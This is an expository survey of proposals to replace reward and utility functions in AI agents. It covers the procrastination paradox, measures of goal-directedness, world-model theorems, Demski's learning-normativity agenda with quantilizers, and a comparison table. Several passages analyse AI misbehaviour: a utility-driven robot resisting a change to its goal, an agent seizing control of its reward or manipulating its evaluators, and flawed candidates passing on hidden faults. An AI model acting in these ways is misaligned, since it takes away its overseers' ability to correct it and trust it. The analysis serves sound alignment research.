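An agent will wait forever only if the benefit of waiting stays large enough to outweigh its doubt that it will press later. Suppose effort carries no penalty and a first press on day t is worth 10 − 1/t. An agent that stays 98% sure of a later press values waiting at no more than 9.6, while pressing on day 3 is worth 9.67. The agent therefore presses by day 3, because the benefit of waiting shrinks while its doubt does not.

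### Judging mistakes by human evaluation

Demski treats endless waiting as an alignment problem, because people might object strongly to a system that did this even if its beliefs were coherent. Nobody has a foolproof way to tell whether an agent will wait forever, so Demski argues that people's own judgement has to be the standard. If people look at what the system is doing and conclude that it should press the button now, and it does not, it is misaligned. The judgement could be the one people would reach after more thought. The system would have to learn from such feedback.

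Kosoy objected that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no optimal policy. Demski replied that we should instead ask for a limit on the agent's mistakes. To make this exact, we can define the agent's loss on a given day as how much better the best available action was than the one it took, according to the evaluator. We then require the total loss over all time to stay below some bound.

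If the bound is 10 and the evaluator counts each day of delay as a loss of 0.5, the agent can wait for at most 20 days. But if the evaluator counts the delay on day t as a loss of only 1/2ᵗ, the total never exceeds 1 and the agent can wait forever without breaking the bound. It can also wait forever if the evaluator shares the agent's confidence that somebody will press later, because the evaluator then sees no mistake. People put off unpleasant tasks for the same reason. The standard therefore works only if the evaluators are more alert to endless delay than the agent is, and no theorem guarantees that they are.

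Demski concedes that a bound of this kind is harder to get for choices than for beliefs. When a logical inductor misprices a theorem, the prover eventually publishes the theorem and the traders who bet on it profit. But an agent that makes a bad choice may never find out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

Kosoy concludes that Demski has not met the burden of proof. Demski seems to believe that logical induction can supply the missing rules for revising desirabilities and can deal with the procrastination paradox, but the essay proves neither. The criticism is fair, because Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions. It cannot even select which statements deserve more thought. They also leave open how an agent with a fixed program should reason about what would happen if it chose differently. Their theorems limit how badly an agent's beliefs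 can go wrong, but an agent can satisfy all of them and still wait forever.

A later paper, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, proves some guarantees about the choices of an agent that faces one decision after another and receives a reward after each. Simple programs take the place of traders, and each recommends an option and promises a certain reward for it. If a program keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to keep testing its advice, and may reject the program only if the rewards fall short of the promises. The agent's own estimates must also not be too high on average. Such an agent learns, for instance, to value a repeated lottery at its average payment.

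This is closer to what Kosoy asked for, because the conditions apply to the agent's actions as well as its beliefs. But it depends on a reward after every decision. In the button example, the penalty for never pressing does not arrive on any day, so an agent learning only from rewards already received would never find out about it.

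## What a replacement for reward and utility must supply

A reward or utility function serves several purposes, and a proposal that drops it must serve them some other way. Which purposes are essential depends partly on what makes a system an agent.

### Adaptation and goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. The paper's example of an agent is a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slides the wrong way a quarter of the time, so heading right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the mouse slid the wrong way three quarters of the time, heading right would work only 30% of the time, and a mouse that had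 learned this would head left.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count a trained policy that no longer learns together with its training process.

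By this definition, whether a chess program is an agent depends on how it works. Suppose the rules change so that the first player to lose every piece wins. A program that searches moves using a written list of rules adapts as soon as somebody edits the list, but a neural network with frozen weights keeps protecting its queen until somebody retrains it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this yes-or-no test with a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random:

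goal-directedness = average of [ln(probability the model gave to the choice) − ln(1/number of options)]

The model chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and we set its reliability to the value that best fits the system. A mouse that can run in two directions and always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69. One that runs towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that runs at random scores 0. A chess program that always found the only winning move among 30 would score 3.4 per move, because consistently choosing the best of 30 options is stronger evidence of a goal than consistently choosing the better of two.

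A thermostat that always switches correctly also scores 0.69 per decision for keeping the room comfortable. With the cooler installed, it always makes the wrong choice and still scores 0.69, because the measure gives the same score for always choosing the worst option as for always choosing the best. MacDermott and colleagues note that attaching a sign would make the second score negative. The measure correctly shows that the thermostat's behaviour is not accidental, but only the adaptation test shows that the purpose belongs to its designers.

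The score depends on what we take the goal to be about. If the goal concerns a program's own actions, any program that never acts at random gets the highest possible score, which is the same problem as the trivial utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about other things, such as states of the world. Easy goals give low scores. In a small grid world, an optimal agent's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when the goal area grew from one square to four, because more policies succeed.

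Each approach partly makes up for a weakness in the other. The measure covers only situations like those in which we observed the system, while the adaptation test concerns what would happen in others. But the test requires someone to label some variables as mechanisms, and MacDermott and colleagues show that the same mouse counts as an agent only with those labels.

The adaptation test seems more useful when looking for a replacement for reward. It requires the effects of actions to influence the choice of actions, either in the system itself or in the process that produces it. A robot that only copies its owner meets this condition through the owner, who would act differently if the effects changed.

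### Comparing, correcting and exploring

To choose actions based on their effects, an agent needs some way to compare those actions. Return and expected utility do this by giving every option a number. Without a comparison, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly has no basis for choosing.

An agent can compare plans without assigning each one a single number. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* against giving advanced AI a utility function, because some objectives are independent and cannot be reduced to each other. A robot whose objectives are clean floors and quiet could reject any plan that leaves the floors dirtier and makes more noise than another, and choose freely among the rest. The robot can act on this rule even though it leaves many pairs of plans unranked.

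The agent also needs feedback that corrects the comparison. A reinforcement learner that expected a reward of 5 and received 2 lowers its estimate. A fixed utility function gets no such correction, because evidence changes the agent's predictions but not what it values. Any mistake the designer made in the function therefore remains, however much the agent learns.

Reward and utility also give an agent a reason to explore. Suppose a robot's old brush cleans 5 rooms a day, and a new brush cleans either 8 or 0, with equal probability. If the robot works for only one day, the new brush is the worse choice, because it cleans 4 rooms on average. Over ten days, trying the new brush on the first day and then keeping the better one cleans an average of 62.5 rooms in total, compared with 50 for using only the old brush. A robot that copies its owner will not try the new brush unless the owner does.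 A purely curious robot will try it, but then has no reason to keep using it if it works.

### Distant consequences and a model of the world

The ten-day calculation works because return credits today's action with later results. An agent that looks only one step ahead needs a designer to supply that credit, as Yang did with formulas for the lunar lander.

An agent that can reach many distant goals must also know a good deal about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this without assuming anything about how the agent works inside. By a world model they mean estimates of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators.) The theorem has these conditions:

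- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the state, receives a goal as an input, and does not act at random.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then open it", or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

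The proof extracts the probabilities by giving the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a push opens a certain door 30% of the time. We tell the agent either to step left and then have at most k of 20 pushes succeed, or to step right and then have more than k succeed. The chance of at most 5 successes is 42%, and of at most 6 is 61%. A perfect agent therefore steps right when k is 5 and left when k is 6. We can infer from this switch that the door opens on roughly 6 pushes in 20, although the agent never reported a probability.

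For a true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.075. The bound is the same for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate if n is 901. So even an agent that usually fails must know its environment well if its goals are long enough.

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did not meet the last condition, because they failed completely at some goals at every depth tested. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

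*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and cannot fully observe the state, provided δ is below one half. For deterministic agents, goals that offer a choice between just two sequences are enough, and the error shrinks faster, at a rate of log n/n. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not have to know the underlying world.

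The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its goals include bets on how often a door will open, and it is unsurprising that an agent good at such bets must know the odds. A robot that only fetches coffee may never need to know them. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not have a world model, because its choices can be consistent with any value of a given probability. Even when we can extract a model from an agent's choices, the agent may not use that model to plan.

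Still, the result limits what we can gain by removing reward. None of its conditions involves reward, so an agent that reaches many long-term goals needs the same knowledge with or without one. The result also takes the goals as given, and a world model does not help choose them.

### New concepts, exploitation and proof

Reward has an advantage when an agent's ontology changes, because the agent receives it in the same way whether it believes in particles or fields. A utility function on worlds, or any replacement that refers to things in the world, needs a rule for translating its goals into the agent's new concepts.

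A utility function also protects an agent from trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent cannot rank breakfast against a walk on the beach, whether the walk is free or costs a euro. It may swap the free walk for breakfast, and then breakfast for the walk that costs a euro, so it pays a euro for a walk it could have had for free. The agent could prevent this by refusing any option worse than one it had already given up, but it would have to remember every option it had given up.

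Vanessa Kosoy says a theory of propositions must supply a language, a rule for revising desirabilities and a proof of good behaviour. Nobody can build an agent without the first two. Engineers can build one without the proof, as they routinely do with neural networks, but a designer who cannot test an agent in every situation that matters needs a proof to know what it will do in the untested ones. Theories of reward often provide such a proof. For example, Jin and colleagues proved a limit on how far a policy falls short of the best one.

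### Setting and correcting the goal

People need a way to give the agent a goal and to change it later. Reward makes this simple, because the owner can start rewarding different behaviour, at least until the agent takes control of the reward. A fixed utility function gives the agent a reason to resist a change of goal. Suppose a robot values only days with clean floors and expects 300 of them a year. If its owner rewrites its utility function to value quiet, it expects only 200 clean days. Quiet has no value under the robot's current function, so the robot would count the change as a loss of 100 clean days a year.

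The forum essay *Free agents* proposes an agent that changes its own goal. The designer supplies an initial evaluation of states of the world, and the agent revises it by reasoning, as a philosopher might revise her views on ethics. The freedom is in the agent's thinking, so its actions could be as restricted as those of a chatbot that only answers yes or no. The essay accepts that such an agent may come to value something its designer never intended. Revision keeps mistakes in the initial evaluation from being permanent, but the essay describes no way to tell whether a revision is an improvement, and it leaves the question of which conditions lead to moral thinking to experiments.

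### Feedback without a final standard

The missing test is part of a general problem. Petersen (2020) observes in *Machines learning values* that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. The forum post *Learning values, or defining them?* suggests treating a learning procedure as a definition of values and asking whether that definition is good, instead of looking for a true reward that the procedure might discover.

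In 2020, Abram Demski proposed a research agenda called learning normativity, where normativity means correct behaviour. The main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly from people who make mistakes, and nobody can state all the rules of English. Neither a textbook nor a record of what people say is a perfect standard, yet a child can learn to speak better than its teachers. Demski's later essay *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* starts from the lack of a perfect loss function, meaning a formula that always scores behaviour correctly. The agenda asks for a system with these abilities:

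- It treats all feedback as possibly mistaken.
- It can reinterpret old feedback. If a robot's owner praised it just after it stopped vacuuming, it may later realise that the owner was pleased about the silence.
- It learns how to learn values, and how to learn that, with lessons at one level informing the others.
- It accepts feedback on its reasoning as well as its results.

Feedback on reasoning could help with Michael Cohen's magic box. People could tell the agent to reject the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera records, even though it fits the data.

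But rejecting one hypothesis does not teach an ordinary Bayesian learner to avoid similar ones. Suppose the learner assigns a probability of 0.4 to the camera hypothesis, 0.2 to a close variant of it and 0.4 to the box hypothesis. When people rule out the first, the learner rescales the others, and the variant's probability rises to 0.33. People would have to find and reject every bad hypothesis separately.

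Demski's first attempt at a solution uses quantilizers. A quantilizer chooses at random from, say, the best 1% of the plans in a distribution that people trust, instead of taking the very best plan. If one plan in 100,000 from that distribution is disastrous, at most one in 1,000 of the top 1% can be. This limits the damage from a flawed value function, but somebody still has to choose the value function, the trusted distribution and the percentage. Demski lets quantilizers choose these too:

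1. Begin with a collection of candidates, each of which contains a value function, a trusted distribution over new candidates, a percentage and a proposed answer to the task.
2. Draw three candidates at random. Use the value function of the first, the distribution of the second and the percentage of the third to choose a new candidate.
3. Repeat this to build a new collection, then start again from that collection.
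4. Stop when another round would leave the mixture of candidates unchanged, and use the answer of one drawn at random.

Demski acknowledges two serious flaws. The designer fixes in advance how each piece of feedback changes the system, so the system cannot truly reinterpret it. Harmful candidates in the first collection could also choose harmless-looking successors with hidden faults and then disappear, leaving nothing for people to reject. One reader doubted that people can give good feedback about learning how to learn, because at that level they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case.

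*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (Saarinen, 2024) compares this design with two others. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms describe how people settle on a convention when they cannot measure each other's happiness. Suppose Alice thinks a cookie matters twice as much to her as to Bob, and Bob thinks it matters half as much to her as to him. They take turns making concessions until they agree on a ratio. Neither 1.2 nor 0.9 would be the true ratio, but Alice gets the cookie if they agree on 1.2, and Bob gets it if they agree on 0.9.

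Richard Pettigrew's method takes a weighted average of the utilities that a person's past, present and future selves assign to each option. In Saarinen's example, saving 15% of one's income has a utility of 3 for the past self, 6 for the present self and 10 for the future self. Saving 10% has utilities of 7, 9 and 4. With equal weights, saving 10% has the higher average, 6.67 to 6.33. If the future self gets half the weight and the other two split the rest equally, saving 15% has the higher average, 7.25 to 6. Somebody must choose the weights, and Pettigrew offers considerations for choosing them but no fixed rule.

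Saarinen judges the three proposals by whether they improve an agent's values over time and whether they leave those values open to change. The conventions can change, but they can also be bad, as when two people agree to rob a bank. Pettigrew's agent must give weight to a future self even if that self will have terrible values. Saarinen therefore considers Demski's design the most promising, partly because each round of selection is supposed to produce better candidates than the last.

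Demski says that the process has many possible end points and that lots of them are "crazy", so the result depends on the first collection. The process can stop changing without having improved. The recursion gives people more places to make corrections, which is valuable, but it still needs a reasonably good start.

Demski's series *Pointing at Normativity* has continued with posts on meaning, agency and how to combine predictions with evidence. Other researchers have worked on narrower parts of the problem. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour. This would help with values that people rarely can act on. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes each person's values in a short text, from which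 a model predicts that person's judgements, instead of assigning a single correct label to each example. The texts keep more than 70% of the useful information in the person's own examples. This lets a system represent disagreement, but someone still has to decide what it should do when people disagree.

### How the proposals measure up

The table shows which of the eight requirements each main family of proposals meets. "Partly" means that only some versions of a proposal meet the requirement, or that they meet it only under restrictive conditions.

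| Requirement | Goal supplied after learning | Internal objectives | Prediction and imitation | AIXI with a utility function | Subjective utility with logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way to compare actions | Partly: only once someone supplies a reward or goal | Met: information, control or free energy ranks them | Partly: a pure predictor needs a separate planner | Met: expected utility ranks policies | Partly: expectations rank acts, but logical induction includes no rule for choosing |
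| Feedback that corrects the comparison | Partly: people can watch the results and replace the reward | Unmet: nothing outside the agent corrects the objective | Partly: new examples and verdicts help, but may be wrong | Unmet: evidence changes beliefs, not the utility function | Partly: expectations change, but no reliable signal of value exists |
| A reason to explore | Met: exploration comes first | Partly: information-seekers explore, but control-seekers may not | Partly: copying gives none, but designers can add trials | Partly: information has value, but bad starting weights can prevent exploration | Partly: proofs require a reward after every decision |
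| Credit for distant consequences | Met: visit counts or a learned model cover the future | Partly: many agents look only a few steps ahead | Partly: an expert's foresight may not extend to unfamiliar states | Met: the agent evaluates whole histories | Partly: it values distant outcomes but may postpone action forever |
| Goals that survive a change of ontology | Unmet: rewards and goals refer to a fixed set of states | Partly: information needs no fixed objects, but control depends on how designers define states | Partly: goals in words can survive if the model interprets them well | Partly: utility on perceptions survives, but utility on worlds needs translation | Partly: the agent can add propositions but has no rule for replacing lost ones |
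| Protection against exploitation | Partly: a reward gives consistent choices, but learned values contain errors | Partly: free energy violates the independence axiom | Unmet: an imitator copies its expert's inconsistencies | Met: a single ranking of policies has no cycles | Partly: the protection covers beliefs, not choices |
| A provable guarantee | Partly: proofs cover small environments or exact counts | Partly: proofs concern learning, not useful behaviour | Partly: nobody has measured the quantities in the safety bound | Partly: the ideal agent is optimal on average, but no program can run it | Partly: proofs cover beliefs in the long run |
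| A way for people to set and correct the goal | Met: people choose the goal and can replace it | Partly: designers can write preferred observations, but curiosity is hard to direct | Partly: people provide examples or instructions, but an agent could manipulate their verdicts | Partly: designers set the goal once, and the agent may resist changes | Unmet: Demski suggests human evaluation but has no working method |
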